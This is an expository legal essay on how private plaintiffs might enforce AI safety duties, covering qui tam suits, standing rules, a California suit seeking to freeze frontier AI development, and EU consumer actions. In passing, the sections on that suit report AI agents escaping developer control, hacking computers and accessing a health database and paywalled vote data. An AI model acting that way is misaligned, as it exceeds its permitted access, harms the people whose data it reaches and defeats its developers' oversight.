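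## Qui tam suits, brought by private people for the government

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called a relator, sues in the government's name for a share of the recovery. The suit combines the relator's information with the government's power to investigate. Such suits were once common, but in federal law they survive only in the False Claims Act and in some laws protecting Native Americans, according to *Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021). The False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government, and Congress strengthened it in 1986 to attract more whistleblowers.

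### How a case runs

In September 2020, Ventavia, which ran three of the sites where Pfizer was testing its COVID-19 vaccine, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. She soon came to believe the sites were breaking the trial's rules. She complained to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her that day, about two weeks after she started. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed.

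Jackson filed her complaint under seal in January 2021, so only the court and the government could see it. The Act requires this so officials can investigate first. They get 60 days, and judges often give them much longer. During that time the Justice Department can demand documents and testimony, a power that plaintiffs in a citizen suit lack. Nobody else can bring a suit on the same facts, so a company doesn't face many relators over one fraud.

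The government then decides whether to join the case, or "intervene". If it does, its lawyers take charge and the relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receive 25 to 30% of any recovery. A defendant that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Jackson pursued her case after the government declined to join it. She alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government had therefore bought a vaccine it would not otherwise have authorized. The government later intervened to ask for dismissal, arguing that her claims had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court had told judges to grant such requests in all but the most exceptional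 cases. The trial judge dismissed Jackson's claims, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision on November 13, 2026.

An engineer who believed a developer had faked safety tests on a model it sold to the government would be in much the same position as Jackson. If the administration wanted to keep using the model, it could probably have her case dismissed. In Mississippi, Judge Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the NAACP's suit against xAI, but she would have had little choice if the suit had been brought under the False Claims Act. Qui tam is therefore most useful when officials don't know about a breach, and much less useful when they have chosen to ignore it.

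### Why relators have standing

Most relators have lost nothing themselves. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court explained why they can still sue. Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer at the agency, accused it of overstating its employees' hours to get more federal grant money. The Court said his possible reward did not give him standing, just as a bet on the outcome of a lawsuit would not. He had standing because the government had been injured and the False Claims Act assigned him part of its claim.

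Assignment works the same way with a private debt. If a shop sells a customer's $100 debt to a collector, the collector can sue even though the customer never did anything to him. Stevens lost anyway, because the Court held that relators cannot use the Act against a state. PubKGroup's *Appointment Cancelled* discusses the footnote in which the Court left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution.

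The government may have a claim to assign to a relator even when a breach of an AI safety framework costs it nothing. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court let a man sue over bow ties marked with expired patents. Congress had prohibited false patent markings and offered half the penalty to anyone who sued. The court held that breaking the law was itself an injury to the United States, and that the statute had assigned part of that claim to him. On this reasoning, Congress could give a relator federal standing to seek a penalty from the developer that released its model without the promised filter, and she would not have to show that the release had endangered her.

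### What the suits have recovered

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* counts every qui tam suit from late 1986 through the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments where the government joined or otherwise pursued the case | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Settlements and judgments where it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
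| Awards to relators | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

Qui tam cases account for 71% of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments over the whole period. By comparison, citizen suits against polluters produced less than $600,000 in penalties over three years, according to May's figures.

Cases the government joined produced 87% of the qui tam money. Declined cases had a much larger share than usual in 2025, 43%, but that figure is misleading because the department counts judgments that defendants are still appealing. About $2.8 billion of the year's total came from three verdicts on appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The government had declined two of those cases, a $1.6 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary and a $290 million one against CVS Caremark. Without them, declined cases would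 have brought in roughly $0.4 billion, close to the previous two years' level.

The number of qui tam suits rose from 712 in 2023 to 980 in 2024 and 1,297 in 2025. TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that nearly all the latest increase came from outside health care and defense. The group believes the Justice Department attributes the growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public records for fraud.

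### Who brings good cases

Critics of the Act have long complained about "professional" relators, outsiders who file one suit after another without having witnessed any fraud. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom 2012) tested that complaint against records of thousands of cases. Repeat relators won less often than people who sued once, but they recovered much more when they won. Gardner found a similar gap in win rates between experienced environmental groups and first-timers. A lower win rate need not mean that repeat plaintiffs file meritless suits, since someone who pursues large and difficult frauds will lose more often.

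Law firms that specialized in representing relators won more often and uncovered larger frauds than less experienced firms. Professional relators filed nearly a fifth of the suits, which surprised Engstrom, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*.

Business competitors also did well in court but recovered little. Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, reports Engstrom's suggestion that competitors may use the Act as one tactic in a wider commercial dispute. This matters for AI because a rival developer would understand a failed safety test better than almost any other outsider and would gain from a delayed release.

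Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, also studied how officials choose which cases to join. Lawmakers often hear proposals to make agencies gatekeepers for private suits, but he noted that there was little evidence on whether gatekeeping works. Recoveries are high in cases the Justice Department joins, which might be because it picks strong cases or only because companies settle when the government appears. He found that the department's decisions depended partly on merit, but also on its workload, its ability to police cozy settlements between relators and defendants, and the defendant's corporate power. A refusal to join is therefore weak evidence that a case is bad. For example, the government declined to join a suit accusing the drugmaker Eli Lilly of underpaying Medicaid rebates, and the relator later won a judgment of about $220 million.

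*Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom, 2014) examines how private suits change a law over time. Justice Department figures show that qui tam suits have shifted away from defense. In 1987, 21 of the 31 suits concerned the Defense Department. In 2025, only 41 of 1,297 did, while 458 concerned health care. A legislature that let relators enforce AI safety duties could expect them to use the law in ways it had not planned.

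### When the Act reaches an AI developer

A developer breaks the False Claims Act only if it knowingly lies in connection with a claim for federal money, so lying to the public about its safety testing is not enough by itself. The usual violation would be selling a model to an agency while misstating how the company had tested or secured it.

The closest precedents are cybersecurity cases, which the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists as a continuing area of work. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with software vulnerabilities while claiming to meet security standards. A former employee had brought the case and received $1.9 million. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken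 into a machine. Plaintiffs like Tamlyn Hunt have found it hard to bring this kind of suit, over a safety failure that has not yet caused harm.

The lie must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many of its staff had lacked the required qualifications. The clinic had billed Medicaid for their work. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out, but called the materiality test "demanding". A breach is not automatically material because the government labeled the rule a condition of payment, and a trivial breach is not enough. If the government knew about the breach and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence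 that the breach was not material.

Suppose a federal agency had bought the model in the invented case under a contract that required the filter. A relator would have a good argument if the agency had asked about the filter before signing, or had refused to pay another supplier over something similar. Her case would be much weaker if the agency's staff had read about the missing filter in the news and kept paying. An agency that depends on a model may have no practical choice but to keep paying, so *Escobar* makes the Act weakest against the developers the government relies on most.

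The amount at stake depends on the model's price, not on how dangerous the model is. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer collected the full amount and a court found the model worthless because the developer had lied about it, the developer could owe triple damages of $600 million, and a relator who had sued alone could receive $150 million to $180 million. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on that price would be $3, so the only substantial liability would be the penalties for individual false claims.

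The administration also writes the contracts, so it largely decides which promises relators can enforce. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay about $17 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in a False Claims Act case about its diversity programs. An administration that cared about safety testing could require it in contracts and rely on relators to expose contractors that lied about it, but another administration could remove the requirement.

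### A qui tam right over safety penalties

A legislature could avoid the need for a government contract by letting relators sue for the penalties in a frontier AI law. California's insurance fraud law similarly lets private people sue in the state's name over fraud on private insurers, although the state has lost no money.

SB 53's penalties are too low to attract many relators. A relator who received 30% of the $1 million maximum would get $300,000, or $180,000 after paying a lawyer 40% of it. Many AI engineers earn more than that in a year, and a relator may be giving up a career. A larger penalty or a guaranteed minimum reward would help.

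But a generous reward can lead to too many suits and excessive penalties if the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The false-marking law behind the bow tie case set a penalty of up to $500 per offense, and few people used it for a long time. In December 2009 an appeals court held that every mislabeled article was a separate offense. Hundreds of suits followed, many of them over patents that had merely expired. One relator sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion lids, which could have cost the company over $10 trillion. He lost because Solo had not meant to deceive anyone. In 2011 Congress ended private suits for the penalty. An AI law should count one broken promise as one violation, perhaps with a daily penalty until the company fixes it.

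Sealing the complaint would suit AI cases because a complaint might describe a security weakness that attackers could use. But the model would stay on sale while officials investigated in secret, and the False Claims Act is mainly a way to recover money. An AI version would need to bring the case more quickly before a judge who could order the company to restore the filter.

It would also have to decide whether outsiders could sue. Under the False Claims Act, a judge must usually dismiss a suit based on allegations that are already public, unless the relator was their original source or the government objects to the dismissal. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with a public release, so a strict version of this rule could bar it from suing. Dropping the rule would let such groups sue, but it would also encourage people to file suits copied from news reports.

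### California's Private Attorneys General Act

Since 2004, California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue for state labor penalties. An employee must first notify the state's labor agency and can sue if the agency doesn't act. She can seek penalties for violations that affected her or her co-workers. The state's supreme court has called this a type of qui tam action. In *Kim v. Reins International* (2020), it let a man continue his PAGA suit after he had settled his own claims, because PAGA required only that he had been an employee who suffered a violation.

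PAGA has produced many cases. The agency receives thousands of notices a year and investigates very few, so private lawyers do most of the enforcing. The agency graded about 1,500 settlements from two fiscal years, and three-quarters failed or barely passed. It said that many plaintiffs' lawyers had not fully protected the workers or the state.

Employers complained that lawyers used minor errors on payslips to extract settlements. Unions replied that many workers had signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration and had no other way into court. Business groups put a measure to replace the act on the November 2024 ballot, then withdrew it when the two sides agreed on a reform, which Governor Newsom signed that July. The main changes were:

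- Employees now receive 35% of the penalties instead of 25%, and the state receives the rest.
- A plaintiff can generally sue only over kinds of violation that she suffered herself.
- An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice owes at most 15% of the usual penalty. If it takes those steps within 60 days afterwards, the limit is 30%.
- Judges can order an employer to change its practices.

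The lower limits for careful employers would adapt well to AI because they reward a developer for checking its own compliance before anyone complains. But copying the rule on personal injury would leave nobody able to sue, because a missing filter affects no particular employee.

Plaintiffs may lack federal standing when a state law departs from the traditional qui tam model, as PAGA does. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), a former employee had won about $102 million, partly for missed meal breaks. The Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing to sue over meal breaks on behalf of others because he had not suffered that violation himself. It declined to treat him like a False Claims Act relator, partly because California could not intervene once his suit had begun. A state that wanted its AI relators to have standing in federal court would need to keep more control over their cases than California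 did.

### The attack on qui tam under Article II

Justice Clarence Thomas revived the constitutional objection in his *Polansky* dissent. He saw "substantial arguments that the qui tam device is inconsistent with Article II", which gives executive power to the president. On this view, suing on behalf of the United States is an executive act, but neither the president nor anyone answerable to him chose the relator to do it. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case.

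In September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a district judge in Florida, accepted one form of the argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and several other companies of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. Mizelle dismissed the case after five years of litigation, holding that a relator exercises so much federal authority that she is an "officer of the United States", whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint.

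The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Branch (2026) relied on an old rule that an officer must hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case and pays at most one reward, and nobody can replace her if she drops out. The court compared her to a surgeon in an 1879 case who examined pension applicants only when they came in. It did not decide whether relators exercise executive power that belongs to the president, or whether the president has enough control over them, and it sent the case back to the district court to settle those questions.

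All five federal appeals courts that have ruled on the officer argument have rejected it, which makes Supreme Court review less likely, according to Mintz's *Zafirov Update* (2026). On May 18, 2026, the Court denied Eli Lilly's request to strike down the qui tam provisions, according to *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had supported Lilly. Four justices must agree to accept a case, and only three have expressed interest.

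Other cases could still raise the question again. The Third Circuit heard argument in March 2026 on the $1.6 billion judgment against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. It then appointed a mediator and had not ruled by October. Two Fifth Circuit judges have urged their court to reconsider its 2001 decision in favor of qui tam, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported in August that an appeal raising the issue was pending there. Morrison Foerster expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

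The main reply to Thomas is that English law allowed qui tam suits for centuries, and the First Congress, which included several of the Constitution's drafters, authorized them in a number of statutes. A 1790 law let an informer who sued an official for failing to file a census return keep half the fine. That law is a useful precedent for AI because it enforced a duty to file a document, and the government had not lost any money. In *Stevens*, the Supreme Court treated this history as nearly conclusive on standing. Thomas answered in *Polansky* that early practice cannot by itself justify something the Constitution forbids, and the founding-era examples did not persuade Mizelle either.

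The Justice Department defended qui tam in the *Zafirov* appeal, although it invoked Article II when it tried to end the NAACP's suit against xAI. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the False Claims Act lets the department investigate first, take over a case or have it dismissed, while Judge Brown found that the Clean Air Act gives officials no power to end a citizen's suit on their own. A federal AI law with the False Claims Act's controls would be more likely to survive an Article II challenge, but it would also let an administration protect a developer it favored.

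State qui tam laws are less vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because Article II applies only to the federal government. Most states also elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which weakens the argument that one person must control all enforcement. In 2022, a California appeals court rejected a separation-of-powers challenge to the state's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA). But state constitutions also separate powers. Two justices of the Texas Supreme Court have questioned whether that state's qui tam provisions are constitutional, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Considers Constitutionality of the False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* (2025).

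## Advocacy organizations as plaintiffs in American courts

To sue in federal court over an AI developer's broken promise, an advocacy group must show that the breach injured its members or the organization itself. Knowing more about the breach than anyone else outside the company is not enough. In 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed standing based on injury to the organization. California's supreme court had taken a broader view in 2023, which probably explains why four non-profits chose a San Francisco state court when they sued five AI developers in November 2026.

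### Suing for members

The federal rule on when an organization can sue on behalf of its members comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), which is unrelated to Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI. North Carolina had barred sellers from printing state quality grades on crates of apples. Washington's growers used their state's grades, which were stricter than the federal ones, and stood to lose sales or pay for new packaging. A state commission that promoted Washington apples sued on their behalf.

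The Supreme Court allowed the suit and set three conditions. At least one member must have standing to sue alone, the case must fit the organization's purpose, and the members must not need to take part individually. The last condition usually rules out damages, because each member would have to prove her own loss, but it seldom prevents an injunction. The commission had no members in the ordinary sense, but the growers elected and funded it, and the Court treated that as close enough.

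An AI safety group's main obstacle is that it needs a member with standing. If no single resident can sue over a slightly higher chance of disaster, an organization of a million residents can't either. The group also can't easily rely on the likelihood that some unnamed member will be harmed. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that let the Forest Service skip public comment on small logging projects. The dissenters thought it likely that some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members would visit the affected land. The majority required an organization to identify at least one member who has been or will be harmed. That requirement casts doubt on the earlier ozone ruling, which relied on a prediction about unnamed members.

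An AI advocacy group would have a stronger claim to standing if it recruited a member with unusual exposure, such as a hospital with vulnerable software. The Supreme Court seems willing to accept groups that exist mainly to litigate. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it accepted a non-profit founded to challenge race-conscious admissions, because the group had identified real members and represented them in good faith. Justice Clarence Thomas has since questioned whether organizations should be able to sue for their members at all, but no other justice joined his opinion.

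### Suing for harm to the organization

In *Sierra Club v. Morton*, the club sued to stop Walt Disney from building a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. It relied on its long record in conservation and chose not to claim that its members hiked there. The Supreme Court held that an interest in a problem was not enough for standing. It reasoned that if expertise and commitment were enough, judges would have no objective way to turn away any other sincere group, however small or new, or any equally committed citizen. The club later amended its complaint to say that its members used the valley, and Disney never built the resort.

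A decade later, the Court accepted a different kind of claim in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sent a Black tester and a white tester to ask about apartments. The landlord's staff told the Black tester nothing was available but offered apartments to the white tester. The group said the landlord's lies had impaired its counseling and referral service for people looking for homes and drained its resources. The Court held that this was a concrete injury, "far more than simply a setback to the organization's abstract social interests."

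Many lower courts then read *Havens* broadly. An organization could often establish standing by showing that it had moved staff or money from other work to oppose the defendant. The doctors' associations in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* made that argument about the abortion drug, saying they had paid for studies, petitions and public education. The Supreme Court rejected this, saying a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something. It called *Havens* an unusual case, in which false information had damaged a service the housing group was already providing, and compared the group to a shop suing a manufacturer that had sold it defective goods.

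The new distinction makes sense because almost every advocacy group spends money opposing something. If that spending were an injury, *Sierra Club v. Morton* would bar only groups that did no work. But the distinction can also be arbitrary. A non-profit that advises hospitals on which AI models to buy might have standing if a developer gave it false test results, but a group that read the same results and warned the public about them probably would not, even if it had spent more.

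An advocacy organization will find it hard to show that it was injured by a developer's failure to publish safety documents. In *EPIC v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2017), a privacy group wanted a federal commission to publish a privacy assessment before it collected voters' data. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the law protected individuals whose data the government collected, which did not include the group because it was not a voter. The court also treated the money the group had spent in response as its own budget choice rather than an injury. A developer accused of withholding a safety framework would make much the same argument, although the frontier AI laws are more clearly meant to inform the general public.

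### Proposition 64

Until 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) let anyone sue "for the interests of itself, its members or the general public," even without an injury.

Some lawyers used this to extract money from small businesses. The best-known offender, a three-lawyer Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group, sued thousands of car repair shops and restaurants in the name of a consumer group that was little more than a front. It found many targets on a state website that listed minor violations by repair shops, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars, less than a business would pay to defend itself. Another lawyer sued nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers. The state attorney general sued both, and the Trevor lawyers gave up their law licenses in 2003.

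Business groups put Proposition 64 on the ballot the next year, and about 59% of voters approved it. To sue, a private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The measure exempted public prosecutors from this requirement. Its preamble declared that only the attorney general and local officials should sue on behalf of the general public.

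In federal court, *Hunt* can allow an organization to sue on behalf of its members. Proposition 64 also ruled out such suits under the UCL. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009), California's supreme court held that a union could not bring a UCL claim over its members' losses because the plaintiff itself must have lost money or property, a rule that also applies to advocacy groups.

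### California Medical Association v. Aetna

California's supreme court decided in 2023 that spending staff time can count as a loss that gives an organization standing to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, believed the policy unlawfully interfered with medical judgment. Its staff investigated, advised members and prepared a guide on how to respond, and the association estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours.

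The lower courts ruled for Aetna. The court of appeal worried that any group could claim an injury merely by doing its usual advocacy. The supreme court disagreed, reasoning that an organization pays for its employees' time and loses the value of that time when they have to spend it on something else.

To sue under the decision, an organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute and that the defendant's practice threatens. It must also have spent money in response to that practice, and the costs of suing or preparing to sue don't count. A front like the Trevor firm's would fail because it had no mission apart from its lawsuits. The court found only that the association had enough evidence of injury to continue, not that it had proved the injury.

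*Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* gives companies a new argument against the Aetna rule. Proposition 64's preamble says that plaintiffs should have been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution," and the California court relied partly on federal cases that read *Havens* broadly. If the federal meaning of injury has narrowed, the UCL's meaning may have narrowed too. But the state supreme court has final authority over the meaning of California statutes, and a San Francisco trial judge must follow its Aetna decision unless that court overrules it.

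### The suit against five developers

*Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, filed on November 12, 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far to use this rule against AI developers. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued seven legal entities across Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the plaintiffs' legal team.

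The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI to improve AI in a self-reinforcing cycle
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
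- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The last two describe reported events. The first two are research programs, and no California statute prohibits them. The plaintiffs mainly answer that the practices create a public nuisance, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports.

Much of the evidence in Platkin LLP's complaint comes from the defendants. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, so this is better evidence than an outside expert's forecast. Some of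 it is weak, though, such as Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world," which he made in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. Executives can also admit that a product is dangerous without admitting that selling it is illegal.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking an order barring the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable ones on the day of filing. The order would also stop the defendants from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable models.

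No defendant had responded by the next day, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling. In California, a defendant has 30 days after receiving the complaint to answer it or to try to move the case to federal court, so neither deadline falls before mid-December.

### Did the developers cause the spending?

According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that each company's models threaten. EconoTimes names Irreplaceable specifically as saying it shifted resources to deal with AI risks. One plaintiff with a valid injury would be enough to keep the case going.

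On an early motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so a detailed account of the diverted work may well be enough to survive. Later the companies could demand timesheets, budgets and emails, and would look for the date each group first discussed a lawsuit. A guide for parents or a training session for schools would resemble the medical association's work. A researcher's summary of escaped agents would count if the group had published it to warn people, but not if the lawyers had requested it for the complaint. Most of the incidents in the complaint became public in September and October, so the plaintiffs had only a few weeks to respond to them before preparing to sue.

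The four groups are also in different positions. The Alliance for Secure AI plainly has a mission that advanced AI could threaten, but campaigning about AI is its normal work, so the companies will ask how it would otherwise have spent the money. A group with a broader purpose can more easily show a change of plan, but it may have more trouble explaining how a particular model threatened its existing mission.

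Each group must also connect its spending to each developer it sues. A group that hired someone to respond to OpenAI's behavior can't cite that salary as grounds for suing Google. All five incidents in the complaint's first paragraph, beginning with the July attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI or Anthropic. In one, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian health database, and in another, an Anthropic model accessed Georgia vote data behind a paywall. Meta has also disclosed escapes of its own.

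The plaintiffs would find it even harder to link the spending to artificial general intelligence, which they describe as a future danger. The UCL lets a judge stop someone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, but the plaintiff must already have lost money. A plaintiff who had spent money because of current research might satisfy both rules, but would first have to persuade the judge that the research is unlawful.

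### Borrowing nuisance law and SB 53

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets plaintiffs sue over a breach of another law, even one that gives private people no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's supreme court let a private company sue supermarkets for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the underlying criminal statute. Proposition 64 would now stop that plaintiff because it had lost nothing, but it didn't change the rule that a UCL claim can rest on another law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the court explained that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

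Nuisance law may bar the four groups' UCL claim. The Civil Code lets a private plaintiff sue over a public nuisance that causes them special injury, "but not otherwise." The companies can argue that the groups are using the UCL to avoid this requirement. The groups can reply that the requirement applies only to nuisance suits, and that the UCL has its own standing test. They could also base their claim on the Penal Code, which makes creating a public nuisance a crime and has no special injury requirement. If the companies are right, the groups might meet the UCL's standing test by showing diverted staff time and still have no usable claim.

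SB 53 is easier to borrow for a UCL claim. Only the attorney general may seek its penalties, but private UCL plaintiffs can't collect penalties anyway. They can ask for an injunction and for the return of money the defendant took from them. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, and it doesn't expressly prevent borrowing. California's legislature can include such a bar, as it did in the state's consumer privacy act, which bars private suits under any other law based on its provisions.

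Developers would reply that the legislature chose one enforcer so that companies would not face suits over every line of a framework. That is a reasonable reading of the policy, but the text and the earlier cases favor the plaintiffs. AB 2013, the training data law that xAI challenged, is of limited use as a comparison because it has no enforcement clause of its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects officials to enforce that law through the UCL, but they have little alternative.

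Borrowing SB 53 would not help the four groups win a freeze, because the act does not require anyone to stop building stronger models. It would suit the Midas Project's complaint much better. If the group could show that OpenAI's release had diverted its staff from other work, and that their response went beyond the group's ordinary work as a watchdog, it could ask a judge to order the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

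### Would a judge order a freeze?

The four groups sued five companies, avoiding one weakness of Hunt's case in Hawaii, which named only one. They argue in their complaint that competition drives each company toward more capable systems, according to EconoTimes. An order against all five would at least restrain several of the main competitors together. The companies might find it harder to stop by agreement, since a separate suit mentioned in Bot Mutiny accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A San Francisco judge's order would still not bind developers in China or any American company outside the case.

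The proposed order would be difficult to apply. A new model can be better at programming but worse at writing, so the order would need a rule for deciding whether it was more capable overall. The developers' strongest systems may also be unreleased, in which case the plaintiffs would not know what level of capability the freeze started from. If the judge applied a separate limit to each company, the order would preserve any lead one had over another on November 12.

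California courts can refuse a UCL injunction that would make them act as a regulator. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital operator lost money when a middleman that was supposed to pay it went bankrupt, and it asked a court to hold the health insurer's payment system unfair. The court of appeal declined, reasoning that judges were badly placed to redesign health care financing. The AI companies could make the same argument and add that the federal government is already involved. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29 that asks companies to arrange outside safety checks. But the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, so the plaintiffs can answer that nobody is regulating the practices they challenge.

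OpenAI has also said that it paused training its most capable models after Florida asked for a similar order, and would not resume until it had more safeguards. That weakens the case for emergency relief against OpenAI, but a company that stops voluntarily can start again, and its statement doesn't cover the other four developers. The non-profits also don't benefit, as California's attorney general does, from a presumption that the public will suffer more than the defendant.

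A narrower order would have a better chance. The judge could require a developer to disconnect test systems from the internet or monitor its agents continuously. Both measures relate directly to the reported attacks. California's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, is closer to this approach.

### Moving the case to federal court

The companies might prefer federal court, where the standing rules are much stricter, but they would have trouble moving the case there. A defendant sued in its home state normally can't move a case on the ground that the parties come from different states, and most of these defendants have their headquarters in California. The suit's only claim is under a California statute. If the plaintiffs relied on the federal computer-hacking law to show that the developers' conduct was unlawful, the companies could argue that the case depends on a question of federal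 law, but judges seldom accept that argument when the claim itself comes from state law.

Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies much. *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* would probably defeat the plaintiffs' claim about diverted resources, but the federal judge would then have to return the case to San Francisco instead of dismissing it. The companies would gain only time, as OpenAI did in Florida's suit. Their better option is to ask the state judge to find that the four groups spent their money on ordinary advocacy or on preparing to sue.

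## Consumer bodies and associations as plaintiffs in Europe

The four non-profits in San Francisco must show that each developer they sued cost them money, but an approved consumer organization in the European Union (EU) doesn't have to show that it was harmed. EU law often settles in advance which organizations may sue, so judges check whether the plaintiff is on the approved list and whether the case fits the organization's purpose. It is much less clear that this helps anyone challenge a frontier model, because the EU gave its executive, the European Commission, the job of policing those models.

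### How an organization qualifies

The main law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, and states have had to apply this one to new suits since June 25, 2023. The directive lets a "qualified entity" sue a business on behalf of consumers for breaking any of the EU laws listed in its annex.

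Member states choose the qualified entities. An organization that wants to sue in other EU countries must be a non-profit with at least 12 months of public work on consumer protection. It must also publish its sources of funding and be independent of anyone, other than consumers, with a financial interest in the suit. Courts in those countries must accept its listing as a qualified entity as proof of standing, though they can check that the case fits the organization's purpose. For domestic suits, each state can set its own criteria or approve an organization for a single case.

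A group that campaigns only on catastrophic AI risk might not qualify, because a qualified entity has to represent consumers. It could ask an established consumer organization to sue instead, but that organization would have its own priorities.

### What it can ask for

A qualified entity can ask for an order that stops or prohibits a practice. It doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless, and no consumer has to sign up. A member state may require the entity to consult the company first, but the entity can sue if the company hasn't stopped within two weeks. American environmental groups usually have to wait 60 days before suing. The directive also allows suits over breaches that ended before the suit began, which the US Supreme Court ruled out under the Clean Water Act in *Gwaltney*.

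Evidence is also less of an obstacle, because once the organization has produced what it can reasonably get, the court can order the company to disclose more, subject to confidentiality rules.

The organization can also seek compensation, repairs or refunds for consumers. Under the directive, an outside funder of these claims can't steer the case or pay for a suit against its own competitor, so an AI company couldn't finance a compensation claim against a rival. A judge who suspects a problem with the funding can refuse the organization standing.

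There is no official count of these suits yet, because member states don't have to send the Commission their first figures until June 26, 2027.

Consumer groups have already used this kind of standing against an AI developer. In May 2025 a German organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order under EU data protection and digital markets law to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused because it provisionally found that Meta was acting lawfully. The organization lost on the substance of its claim, which the court in Tamlyn Hunt's Hawaii case against OpenAI never reached.

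### The AI Act joins the list

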